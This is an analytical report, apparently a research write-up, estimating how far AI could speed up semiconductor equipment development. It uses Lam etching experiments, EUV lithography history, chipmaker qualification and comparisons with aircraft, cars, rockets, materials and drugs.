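The work goes 2.4 times as fast if machine time is the constraint, but only 1.24 times as fast if engineers mostly wait for the results of each batch. Both times in the table are realistic. In the slide deck *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, study co-author Gottscho (2024) puts a real recipe at half a day, but allows 12 to 120 hours to collect microscope images in each cycle of work on deep holes.

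Lam has since used the approach on real processes. Kanarik said in 2023 that it was working well but was still in its infancy. A year later, Gottscho wrote in his slides that the hybrid method saves "countless hours and millions of dollars", but the figures he gave for it came from the game. Lam does not seem to have published a comparison of calendar time on real wafers.

Even a very good algorithm would have to tune recipes repeatedly. Kanarik points out that each new stack of materials or new machine needs its own tuning, and that a recipe from three years ago would probably give a slightly different result today. Past data helps, but there may be little of it for recipes close to the one an engineer needs. Faster tuning would therefore save a little time in many projects.

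### Faster simulation and measurement

Toolmakers and their suppliers have published much larger speedups for other tasks. Applied Materials reports that its simulations of how a wafer's surface changes during processing run up to 35 times faster on Nvidia's hardware and software, cutting a week-long study to a day. Its simulations of how materials behave at the atomic level run up to 10 times faster than on ordinary processors. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency*, an Nvidia manager put the speedup for software that simulates chip processes and devices at 20 to 100 times.

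| Task | Reported step speedup | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulating materials at the atomic level | Up to 10 | Applied Materials |
| Simulating the surface of a wafer | Up to 35 | Applied Materials |
| Simulating chip processes and devices | 20–100 | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Measuring the shape of etched holes | 100 | Gottscho |
| Replacing an etching simulation with a neural network | About 370,000 | Calculated from Gottscho |

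The last figure compares a simulation that takes eight minutes with a neural network that imitates it in 0.0013 seconds. Lam trained the network on 240,533 simulations. Researchers elsewhere are working on similar networks because the most detailed simulations are much slower than Lam's. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper on one such network, reports that each takes several hours to days.

A network that fast lets an algorithm play the etching game millions of times, but the network only predicts what the simulator would have predicted, so it repeats the simulator's errors about real wafers. Gottscho argues that engineers can learn a lot from virtual worlds that are not precisely predictive, and the game is a good example. Engineers would still need real wafers to test whether a recipe works.

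None of these companies reports what share of a project was spent on the task it sped up. If engineers spend 10% of a development cycle waiting for surface simulations, making the simulations 35 times faster would make the whole cycle 1.108 times as fast. Making them 100 times faster would raise that only to 1.110, because almost no waiting time is left after the 35-fold speedup.

Lam's measurement figure is more promising because it applies to a physical step in each test-and-redesign loop. Engineers usually check the shape of a deep hole by cutting a thin slice from the wafer and looking at it under an electron microscope. By Gottscho's figures, preparing the slice and collecting and processing the images takes 13.5 to 144.5 hours. If measurement becomes 100 times faster and the rest of the loop takes 12 hours, the whole loop becomes 2.1 to 11.6 times faster. Engineers could combine that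 with an algorithm that needs fewer loops. Gottscho presents the 100-fold gain as what real-time measurement offers, but gives no results from a completed project.

Laura Matz, chief science and technology officer at the materials supplier Merck KGaA, told the SEMICON West conference that optimising one step saves little time unless the next one speeds up too, Semiconductor Engineering reports. She also said that a company can't tell whether a new material works until a factory has fully processed it on a wafer. Merck's initial estimate is that algorithms could halve the number of test wafers. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a 2026 review, describes a possible future in which physical runs are only rare checks on virtual experiments.

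### How long EUV lithography took

EUV lithography shows that a machine built on a new principle can take decades to develop. Older scanners use longer wavelengths and focus the light with glass lenses. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the new machines had to use extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. They also needed a new light source, in which 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second are each hit twice by a laser and turned into a plasma that emits EUV light.

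Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s and presented them to a sceptical audience in 1986. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, gives dates for most later milestones.

| Milestone | Year | Years until the first consumer product, in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First images presented | 1986 | 33 |
| ASML starts its EUV programme | 1997 | 22 |
| Small team starts building a prototype | 2001 | 18 |
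| First prototypes shipped to research centres | 2006 | 13 |
| First pre-production machine shipped | 2010 | 9 |
| First production machine shipped | 2013 | 6 |

ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on extreme ultraviolet lithography over 17 years, an average of about €350 million a year. Others paid for much of the rest. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), an independent history, reports that a consortium led by Intel committed $250 million in 1997 to research at US national laboratories.

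Forecasts of when EUV would be ready were far too early. Intel's consortium wanted a machine ready for factories in 2004. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted he was 13 years out. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* (2019) reports that in 2003 Intel planned to use EUV in 2009. By the mid-2000s, the three companies still developing EUV machines, ASML, Nikon and Canon, were promising production models by 2009, but Nikon and Canon later gave up.

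The light source was the main cause of the last decade of delay, according to *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* (van Gerven, 2025). A weaker source has to shine on each wafer for longer, so the machine processes fewer wafers per hour and each one costs more. According to Laser Focus World, the American company Cymer had an unstable source of about 30 watts in 2007 and first showed how to reach 250 watts in 2014. The first production source, at about 250 watts, allowed around 125 wafers per hour. Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, were not satisfied with the machines' productivity until 2018.

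If AI had halved the seven years it took to raise the EUV light source's power from 30 to 250 watts, and nothing else had held up the machine, EUV chips would have reached consumers in about 2015 or 2016 instead of 2019. Measured from the start of ASML's programme, development would have taken 18.5 years instead of 22, a speedup of 1.19 times. That would have been worth a great deal of money to ASML and its customers, but it is much less than the speedups vendors announce for individual steps would suggest.

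Engineering difficulty explains only part of the delay. VerWey also describes several years when money or urgency was lacking. The US Department of Energy stopped paying for its EUV programme in the 1990s. In the early 2000s, chipmakers found ways to print smaller features with older scanners, so they needed EUV less urgently. The industry also spread its efforts over at least four possible successors to those scanners, and in 1997 a task force ranked EUV fourth. Better predictions of which technology would work might have saved more time than faster design of any single technology. Similarly, in drug development, choosing the right target matters more than producing candidates quickly.

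ASML's customers also accounted for some of the time. Benschop told Hofman that after the first machines arrived, chipmakers needed one or two generations of chip technology to learn to use EUV fully. They had to adapt the light-sensitive chemicals, the chip-design software and the masks that carry the circuit pattern, and a change to one affected the others. AI could help with each of these, but only if several companies adopted it and shared their results quickly.

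### The price and build time of a machine

ASML and Nikon quoted prices of $15 million to $20 million per EUV machine in 2001. By 2010 the price was $120 million, and the most expensive machines now cost about $400 million, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold*. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from many suppliers.

High prices limit the number of test machines. ASML sent customers only seven pre-production machines, the first in 2010, before it shipped a production model in 2013. With so few machines in use, rare faults take a long time to appear. A carmaker, by contrast, may build dozens of prototypes of a single model.

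Building each machine is slow too. In 2019 the German company Trumpf took 10 weeks to assemble the laser that hits the tin droplets, which is just one part of the machine. Intel began calibrating its first High NA scanner about four months after ASML shipped the first modules. The supply of optics also limits how many scanners ASML can make. James (2026) reports in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* that the first new building at Zeiss's site opened four years after the groundbreaking. AI engineers could design a better mirror, but that wouldn't speed up construction of the building.

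### From a 1,000-watt demonstration to a product

In February 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt EUV source, when its most powerful source in industrial use produced 600 watts. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the engineers used stronger laser pulses, increased the tin droplets from 60,000 to 100,000 per second, and shaped each droplet before the main pulse so that it would give off more light.

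ASML expects to sell a scanner with such a source in 2030 or later, at least four years after the demonstration. Chipmakers waited about as long for a satisfactory 250-watt machine after Cymer showed in 2014 how it could be done, even though the new source improves on a working product. These two cases give forecasters a starting point for estimating the lag between a working component and a finished machine, but they are too few to establish a rule, and the newer one is still a plan.

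An ASML spokesperson told van Gerven that no obstacles remained to industrialising the source, but the upgrade takes a long time because it requires other changes too. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* reports that more droplets produce more debris, so the machine needs a new collector. It also needs mirrors that lose less light and faster stages to move the wafer and the mask. Other companies must develop chemicals and protective films that can withstand the stronger light. Even the faster droplet generator is years from commercial use.

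These changes also interfere with one another. In Voncken's example, running a machine faster takes stronger motors and lasers, which produce more heat. The parts then expand, and the machine becomes less accurate. Simulation should help a lot here, because the physics of heat and expansion is well understood and ASML can check its models against machines already in use. An upgrade is therefore a better candidate for AI than a machine based on a new principle, for the same reason that BMW could trust its simulations of a car that closely resembled an earlier one.

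ASML's plans do not yet imply faster progress. The power of its EUV source rose from 250 watts in 2018 to 600 watts in early 2026, or about 12% a year. Reaching 1,000 watts in 2030 would require growth of about 14% a year, or less if the product arrives later. Before the demonstration, ASML already planned to reach the corresponding speed of 330 wafers per hour by about 2030. The demonstration kept that plan on track but did not bring it forward. ASML may now publish cautious dates because missed targets for the first EUV source angered its customers.

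Another upgrade will take longer still. ASML is working with TSMC and Samsung on larger masks for its High NA scanners, with a trial in 2031 and use in factories from 2033, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML werkt met TSMC en Samsung aan productievere EUV* (2026). TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* reports an expected productivity gain of 40%. Seven years is a long time to change an existing machine, but mask makers presumably have to change their equipment too.

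### AI in toolmakers' own engineering

As of December 2026, no toolmaker seems to have published a measured reduction in a machine's whole development cycle, though several have announced that they are aiming for one.

ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in 2025 and said that one purpose of the partnership was to bring products to market faster. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists among the first uses finding software problems early, searching machine logs for the cause of a fault, and writing technical documents. Faster log searches could shorten debugging at customers' sites. In June, ASML (2026) reported that AI also helps calibrate its EUV sources with less trial and error, and that early tests at a customer had increased the power reaching the wafer. Like a good etching recipe, this improves the settings of an existing machine. ASML did not report how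 much time it saved.

Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition machines, also has a goal but no results so far. The president of its American business said at SEMICON West that the company needs to significantly shorten the time it takes to design and demonstrate its equipment, with help from AI.

Applied Materials has the most specific target. Its new EPIC Center in Silicon Valley is meant to cut the time from early research to full-scale manufacturing by as much as half, according to Electronics Buzz's *Applied Materials, SCREEN Partner on Advanced Wafer Cleaning Tech at EPIC Center*. The trade publication AEI describes the traditional route for a new chip technology as a series of separate stages that can take 10 to 15 years. The centre instead brings chipmakers, suppliers and university researchers into the toolmaker's own laboratories. If it succeeds, the whole process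 would be up to twice as fast, which is about the same as the fastest Chinese carmakers' lead. The main method would also be similar, because the companies involved would work side by side instead of in turn. AI may contribute, but it would not be possible to tell from the result how much.

The lack of measured results is not strong evidence that AI has failed to help, because a project that takes 10 to 15 years can't have started and finished since AI became good at engineering. Upgrades should provide evidence first. ASML plans faster versions of its standard EUV scanner for 2027 and 2029. If AI is shortening upgrades, later versions should start to arrive less than two years apart. But ASML could also keep to its schedule and use AI to build better machines, and then the release dates would not reflect the gain.

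### New Chinese EUV machines

Export controls prevent China from buying EUV scanners, so several Chinese groups are trying to build their own. Their progress could in principle show how fast a company can develop such a machine now that better software exists and everyone knows the method works.

The startup Langdao Silex, founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source in October 2026 with an output of about 15 watts, half of what Cymer had in 2007. The company expects to sell it in three to five years but still has to solve problems with power and long-term stability, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. They also suspect that prototype announcements serve to attract funding and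 put pressure on the export controls.

A separate project has reportedly built a whole prototype machine in Shenzhen. Notebookcheck, in *China successfully develops EUV machine prototype*, expects it to mass-produce chips by 2028 or 2030, three to five years after the prototype became public in December 2025. ASML took 13 years to get from its first prototypes to the first consumer product, so the project would have to move 2.6 to 4.3 times as fast to meet those dates.

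Even then, AI would not deserve all the credit. The team included former ASML engineers who reverse-engineered the company's machines, and sources quoted by TrendForce (2025) thought the project would have been nearly impossible without them. These engineers already knew which light source and mirrors to use, something ASML and its partners had spent years finding out.

China's work on older scanners is further along. In July 2026, China began producing its own immersion scanners, which use deep-ultraviolet light and a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial use. Chinese engineers took years to reach production even though they had a proven design to aim for, as ASML has sold scanners of this type for about two decades.

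## Which comparison best fits semiconductor equipment

Toolmakers have measured how much AI speeds up single tasks, but not how much it shortens the development of a whole machine, so a forecast has to rely on evidence from industries with longer records. No single industry matches all of the work involved. Tuning an etching recipe resembles work in a materials laboratory, while developing a scanner that uses a new kind of light is more like developing an unfamiliar type of aircraft. Both the recipe and the scanner also have to satisfy a chipmaker, which loses money whenever its production line stops.

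### How chipmakers qualify a machine

An Applied Materials executive said at a briefing reported by Digital Today that the company first develops a process in its own laboratory, using test chips it makes with the same dimensions as a customer's products. It then runs machines in the customer's factory for learning or demonstration, and finally on the customer's own wafers. Chipmakers used to write a specification and wait for a machine that met it, but they now want proof before delivery because stopping a line of advanced machines to test a new one costs too much.

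ACM Research, which makes wafer-cleaning machines mostly in China, calls the machines it places with customers for evaluation "first tools". Chipmakers already do a lot of testing, and ACM Research says test wafers typically make up 20% to 30% of the wafers circulating in a factory. According to Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), chipmakers judge a machine on its process performance, productivity, defects, support and overall cost. Once they qualify a machine, they generally keep it for that process step and node (a generation of chip technology) as long as it performs to specification.

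The clearest figures for how long this takes are in the *Annual Report on 10 K* for 2025 from Veeco, a US company whose products include machines that heat wafers with lasers. Qualification typically lasts 12 to 18 months, though some machines never qualify, and the increase to volume production often takes another 12 to 24 months. Together, these two stages take two to three and a half years, on top of the three to twelve months Veeco needs to obtain parts and build a machine.

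One of Veeco's newer products heats the surface of a wafer for nanoseconds. Veeco (2023) announced the first shipment to a leading maker of logic chips in November 2023. More than two years later, a customer accepted its evaluation machine and ordered one more, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Veeco receives follow-on order for Nanosecond Annealing System*. Veeco expects another chipmaker to finish its evaluation in 2027. The company does not name these customers, so these dates don't show how long any single evaluation took. ACM released one line of cleaning machines in 2016, and customers were still evaluating them, according to its annual report for 2024.

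Chipmakers tend to keep a qualified machine for a whole node, so a small time saving can be worth very little or a great deal. Suppose a chipmaker chooses its machines every two years. A toolmaker that would have met the deadline anyway gains little by finishing three months early, but one that would have missed it by a month avoids a two-year wait for the next chance. There are exceptions to this practice. ACM expects chipmakers to consider replacing a cleaning machine that limits the share of working chips, and Intel added High NA lithography to a node it had designed without it.

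High NA also shows that a toolmaker may call a machine ready before a customer relies on it. The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* reports that Intel accepted a second-generation scanner in December 2025, when the machine could process 175 wafers an hour and align layers to within 0.7 nanometres. In February 2026, ASML's chief technology officer declared the technology ready for high-volume use, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips*. ASML announced the first high-volume product in July, 27 months after Intel finished installing its first machine.

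### Six industries compared

The table summarises the cases in earlier sections. Its entries are judgements about typical projects, and each industry includes exceptions.

| Industry | Accuracy of the models | Cost and build time of a test article | Time for a test to show its result | Tolerance of failure | Who decides acceptance | Novelty of the design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
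| Military aircraft | Good in ordinary flight, poor at high angles of attack | Very high; years | Hours for a flight, years for all the tests | Low | The armed forces | Moderate to high |
| Cars | High for crashes, lower for durability | Moderate; weeks to months | A fraction of a second for a crash, months for wear | High in tests | The carmaker, after legally required tests | Low |
| Rockets | Too low to skip test flights | Very high; months | Minutes at first, a day or more later | High without a crew | The company for its own payloads, NASA for its crews | Moderate to high |
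| New materials | Good for stability, poor for synthesis | Low; a day or two | Hours for structure, years for durability | High | Researchers, then industrial buyers | High |
| Drugs | Good for chemistry, poor for benefit to patients | Low for a molecule, very high for a trial | Days to weeks in the laboratory, months to years in patients | High in the laboratory, low in patients | A regulator | High |
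| Semiconductor equipment | Good for heat and motion, rough for plasmas | From about $1,000 and half a day for a recipe to $380 million and many months for a scanner | Minutes to hours for a measurement, 12–18 months for qualification | High in the toolmaker's laboratory, low on a production line | The chipmaker | Low for most upgrades, high for new principles |

The entry on models reflects the physics that toolmakers have to predict. ASML can calculate how a hotter motor will expand the parts around it, whereas Lam's etching simulator matched real results only qualitatively. Applied Materials uses physical test chips, which also suggests that it does not trust simulation alone for new processes.

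The figures for cost and build time range widely because a recipe needs only a wafer and some time on an existing machine, whereas a High NA scanner costs close to $380 million, arrives in about 250 crates and takes several months to install (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*).

Digital Today reports that a laboratory can examine about seven samples a day by cutting them out and putting them under an electron microscope, while measuring a dedicated test chip takes about three minutes. The test chip method is 23 times as fast if the laboratory works eight hours a day, or 69 times if it works around the clock. Neither method shortens the wait for a fault that appears only after months of use.

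Chipmakers tolerate little failure because they are reluctant to interrupt production. Intel limited its risk by qualifying the same layers of its processors on both High NA and older EUV machines. According to Lam, a chipmaker chooses its equipment alone and has to live with the choice for the rest of the node, which supports the entry on acceptance. As for novelty, most innovation at ASML comes in small steps, but EUV required a new light source and mirrors in place of lenses.

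### Recipes and self-driving laboratories

The closest match is between recipe development and self-driving laboratories. Lam's engineers do nearly the same job as the software in such a laboratory, and failed experiments are cheap in both.

A recipe also needs less work after the experiments than a new material does. The chipmaker can run it on a machine it already owns, with gases it already buys, without building a new factory. Faster experiments should therefore shorten a recipe project by a larger proportion than they shorten the 10 to 20 years it takes to turn a new material into a product.

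The sixfold median reduction in experiments does not apply to semiconductor equipment because it was measured mostly against random search, not an experienced engineer. Lam's simulated comparison with its best engineer implies a speedup of 1.24 to 2.4 times, which is a better guide to recipe development than any result from the materials laboratories.

The comparison also fails after the recipe meets its own targets, because an etched hole has to work with the hundreds of steps before and after it, while a chemist can publish a good sample on its own. If the next machine cannot fill the hole with metal, the etching team has to start again. AI could help by tuning several steps together, but chipmakers and rival toolmakers would have to share data they normally keep private.

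### Upgrades and cars

An upgraded machine usually resembles its predecessor, as a new car does, so the toolmaker can rely more on simulation and reuse most of the parts. Lam offers many of the advances in its newest products as upgrades to older machines, which would be impossible if it designed each generation from scratch. Toolmakers should also be able to use the methods of the fast Chinese carmakers, such as reusing tested parts and working closely with suppliers.

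Unlike a semiconductor equipment maker, a carmaker decides for itself when its product is finished, provided the car passes the legal tests. BMW could skip a set of crash prototypes because it trusted its own simulations. ASML would have to convince TSMC, Samsung and Intel separately, and each has different chips at risk.

An upgrade can also force other companies to change their products, whereas a new car rarely requires changes to the roads. High NA optics halve the area a scanner can print in one exposure, from 858 to 429 square millimetres, so chipmakers have to print the largest chips in two parts and join them accurately. Larger masks would avoid this, and Intel has spent more than three years preparing for them with ASML, mask makers and suppliers of software and materials, according to Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026).

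The car industry's record is therefore a reasonable guide to the part of an upgrade that happens before the machine leaves the toolmaker. It is probably too optimistic for upgrades that change the mask, the light-sensitive chemicals or the layout of the chip.

### Machines on new principles and unfamiliar aircraft

The T-7A's models failed at high angles of attack even though most of the aircraft's design was conventional. Engineers have even fewer measurements for checking a model of a scanner with a new light source, so the T-7A's record may overstate how well modelling would work for such a scanner.

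Toolmakers have some advantages over aircraft makers. No one dies if a prototype scanner breaks down, and engineers can run a light source on a test stand for months before the mirrors are ready. Toolmakers can also sell an unfinished machine to customers who want to learn how to use it, as ASML did with its early EUV scanners. But few could copy SpaceX and treat the whole machine as expendable.

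A new scanner must also compete with older ones that keep improving. Cutress cites modelling by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a High NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary EUV exposure, and the new machine becomes cheaper for most layers only around 2030. Until then, a chipmaker can get a similar pattern by exposing the wafer twice on a machine it already has. An air force that needs a new trainer seldom has such a good substitute, so the aircraft record doesn't reflect a delay that toolmakers may face after the engineering is done.

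### Qualification and drug trials

Qualification resembles a drug trial in that an outside organisation decides whether the evidence is good enough, and part of the evidence takes a fixed time to collect. Both come late, when a failure is most expensive. A better design can raise the chance of passing without shortening the test, as seems to have happened with AI-designed drugs in Phase 1.

Machines have a major advantage, however, because engineers can repair and adjust them during qualification, while a drug company that changes its molecule during a trial has to start again. Chipmakers can also adopt a machine gradually, using it for one or two layers at first and keeping the old machine as a backup. A production machine also runs day and night. By September 2026, Intel and ASML had processed more than a million wafers with High NA across certification, research and production, according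 to ASML (2026).

Running more machines at once reveals random faults sooner, but not faults caused by wear. In an invented example, a control fault occurs at random about once every 1,000 hours of operation. One machine running continuously takes 42 days on average to show it, and ten machines take about four. If a seal wears out after 5,000 hours, ten machines take as long as one, about seven months. A toolmaker could save time on random faults by supplying more test machines, if it could afford them, but it would need an accelerated test or a trusted model of wear to save time on the seal.

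The drug comparison is therefore too pessimistic about random faults and problems that engineers can fix on site. It is more accurate for wear and contamination that build up slowly, and for cases where a chipmaker wants to see a full year of stable production.

### A forecast for an eight-year project

Suppose developing a new generation of machine takes eight years. Design takes 20% of the time, building and testing prototypes 35%, integration 15% and qualification 30%. Integration means getting the machine's parts and recipes to work together and with neighbouring machines. These shares are assumptions, since toolmakers do not seem to publish such a breakdown, although 2.4 years for qualification is within the two to three and a half years that Veeco's figures imply. If the four stages become a, b, c and d times as fast, the project takes

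T = 1.6/a + 2.8/b + 1.2/c + 2.4/d years

The speedups below come from the five industries, but assigning them to stages is another assumption:

- **Aircraft:** a generous reading of the T-7A's record is that digital tools halved the time to first flight. This makes design twice as fast and halves the first half of the prototype stage, cutting it from 2.8 years to 2.1.
- **Cars:** the fastest makers' twofold lead applies to everything before qualification.
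- **Rockets:** SpaceX's ratio of 1.67 to NASA applies to the same three stages.
- **Materials:** the sixfold reduction in experiments applies to integration, where engineers tune recipes.
- **Drugs:** Insilico's saving in discovery, taken as 2.5 times, applies to design.

| Speedups borrowed from | Design | Prototypes | Integration | Qualification | Total years | End-to-end speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
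| None | 1.60 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| Aircraft | 0.80 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 6.5 | 1.23 |
| Cars | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 5.2 | 1.54 |
| Rockets | 0.96 | 1.68 | 0.72 | 2.40 | 5.8 | 1.39 |
| Materials | 1.60 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Drugs | 0.64 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Best of the five at each stage | 0.64 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 4.6 | 1.72 |
| The same, with qualification twice as fast | 0.64 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 3.4 | 2.33 |

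The row for cars fits an upgrade best, and the row for aircraft fits a machine with much new technology. A machine based on an entirely new principle would probably take more than eight years before any reduction. The figures for cars and rockets also include the effects of organisation, working hours and reused designs, so a toolmaker that bought the software and changed nothing else should expect a smaller reduction.

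The twofold speedup of qualification in the last row does not come from any of the five industries, but it shows how much that stage matters. Adding it to the best-case row saves another 1.2 years, more than making design 2.5 times as fast does. If everything before qualification took no time, the project would still take 2.4 years, a 3.3-fold speedup.

The result also depends on how much of a project's time each stage takes. In the next table, the design-heavy project spends 40% of its time on design, 25% on prototypes, 15% on integration and 20% on qualification. The qualification-heavy project spends 10%, 30%, 15% and 45% on the same stages. These shares are also assumptions.

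| Speedups applied | Original shares | Design-heavy | Qualification-heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant design, nothing else | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Aircraft | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Cars | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.38 |
| Best of the five at each stage | 1.72 | 1.96 | 1.50 |
| The same, with qualification twice as fast | 2.33 | 2.44 | 2.27 |

When only design gets faster, the overall speedup depends mainly on the share of the project's time that design used to take, but when every stage gets faster, each stage's share hardly matters. A forecaster who expects AI to help throughout a project therefore needs to know less about its schedule than one who expects AI to help only designers.

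### The case for much larger gains

These forecasts assume AI will do roughly what good software and organisation have done before. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill expect much more in Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions. In their chip technology feedback loop, AI takes over the thinking done by researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the resulting better chips help it improve the next ones.

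The chip technology loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the computing power that a dollar buys, because the next doubling of effort then comes sooner than the last. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought expects fewer than five if only the thinking increases, because laboratories and test wafers are inputs too, but still thinks more than one is likely. It gives the loop about a 65% chance of accelerating on its own, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. It estimates that chips could improve about a millionfold before they reach physical limits.

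Forethought estimates that each round of the loop is delayed by many months, the time needed to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips. A reader later suggested online that improvements at ASML presumably take longer because they often require new chip factories, and Forethought agreed. Forethought also accepts in the paper that hardware experiments have to be done in the physical world.

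That concession weakens the case for rapid new scanners more than the case for the loop. Nvidia can design better chips for existing machines, and Forethought expects companies to begin with such improvements because they arrive sooner. Computing power could therefore grow quickly for some years while scanners improve slowly. Equipment development time becomes important once designers have made most of the gains possible with existing machines.

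Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) proposes a way to speed up the physical work as well. At first, AI directs human workers through cameras and earphones or similar devices. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double individual workers' output, that better organisation could triple firms' output, and that former office workers could double the number of manual workers. They round the product of these three gains to a tenfold increase in physical output. Robots then build more robots, and their number initially doubles in about a year.

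For a toolmaker, this could mean more prototypes, faster suppliers and quicker construction. According to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Zeiss took nearly nine times as long to open its new optics building. An optics factory presumably needs much tighter control of dust and vibration, but the gap suggests that some construction times are far from a physical limit.

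In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The calculation uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others and assumes no new production technology. The present economy has too few robots and machine tools to grow that fast immediately, so its overall output would take several years to double the first time.

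Delays in building things slow this growth without stopping it. In one version of Binder's calculation, the economy doubles in about ten and a half months if new equipment and buildings are useful immediately, and in about 18 months if equipment takes half a year and buildings take two years. But the calculation uses averages for broad industries, and Binder notes that some specialised equipment already takes more than a year to deliver. EUV scanners are an extreme example, and a shortage of them could hold back chip production while most other industries grew.

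### Physical experiments as a bottleneck

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Binder asks how fast an economy can copy machines it already knows how to make. Ten times as many factories could make ten times as many existing scanners, which would greatly increase computing capacity, but the first scanner of a new type might arrive no sooner. If the industrial explosion happens, forecasts of computing capacity would depend less than they do now on how long new equipment takes to develop.

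Binder also argues that a few tasks need not hold everything back. If humans still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This addresses a shortage of workers, but adding workers would not shorten a six-month reliability test.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reviews about a dozen objections to very rapid economic growth and finds many of them weak. For example, energy use could expand about a thousandfold, so energy need not stop growth soon. Epoch considers growth of 30% a year or more at some point this century about as likely as not. It also accepts that growth might not take off if AI could not do 25% of tasks and the other tasks depended heavily on them. A single project faces a stricter limit, because if a quarter of its calendar time stays fixed, it can never be more than four times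 as fast, however many resources the economy has.

Jones and Trammell expect physical experiments and sequential steps to limit research even when AI is very capable. Davidson and Hadshar partly agree. They write that some technologies may not speed up until after the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers first need more physical infrastructure for experiments. On that view, new kinds of chipmaking machine could be among the later technologies to benefit from an AI boom, but they would eventually gain from better simulators, cheaper prototypes and laboratories that run all night.

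### Objections to using past cases

**The evidence mostly predates the AI of late 2026.** The carmakers and aircraft makers in the earlier sections used software that ran the calculations engineers specified. Binder points out that AI systems now produce original proofs of long-standing mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Unlike crash simulations, such systems could diagnose faults, choose tests and negotiate design changes between departments.

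This is a good reason to expect more than the aircraft record suggests. To test it, suppose AI does the analysis and decision-making in every stage ten times as fast, and that this work makes up all of design, half of prototyping, half of integration and a third of qualification. The eight-year project then takes 0.16 + 1.54 + 0.66 + 1.68 = 4.04 years, a speedup of 2.0. Making the same work a hundred times as fast raises the speedup only to 2.2. The past cases are still useful because they show how long the remaining work takes, and cleverer engineers would not shorten that work. The estimate would be too low if AI also made many physical tests unnecessary, which depends on how well its models predict the behaviour of new machines.

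**Many of the delays came from institutional decisions rather than physics.** EUV research lost its government funding in the 1990s, and Veeco's *Annual Report on 10 K* notes that the timing of an order often depends on a customer's budget. Cutress writes that Intel was slow to adopt EUV and that its caution led to years of delay. Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that TSMC says it has no plans to use High NA in the near term because it is too expensive.

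These delays could shrink a great deal, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines when governments paid for companies to overlap stages. But better engineering does not automatically remove them. If ASML had finished its High NA scanner two years earlier at the same price, TSMC would have had the same reason to wait. AI would have to make the machine cheaper, which is ordinary engineering, or predict its performance so reliably that buyers committed sooner. Earning that trust would probably take several machine generations in which the predictions came true.

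**Extreme demand would make buyers accept more risk.** A chipmaker that could sell every chip at a high price might put a new scanner straight into production and fix the faults later. Wartime governments have bought weapons on similar terms. If AI made computing power valuable enough, chipmakers could also afford to set aside a whole production line for testing.

High demand does not necessarily make chipmakers more willing to try new machines. In July, ASML (2026) raised its 2026 sales forecast to between €43 billion and €45 billion, a sign that chipmakers are eager for equipment. Yet Digital Today describes them as less willing to test equipment on their own lines, because each hour of lost production now costs more. High demand raises the value of proven machines as well as new ones, so a buyer in a hurry may order more of the old type. Chipmakers have more reason to try a new machine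 when suppliers cannot deliver enough of the old ones, or when it can make chips that the old ones cannot. Even then, a bad machine could spoil wafers that have already been through hundreds of other steps, so most buyers would probably use a new machine for only a few layers at first, as Intel did.
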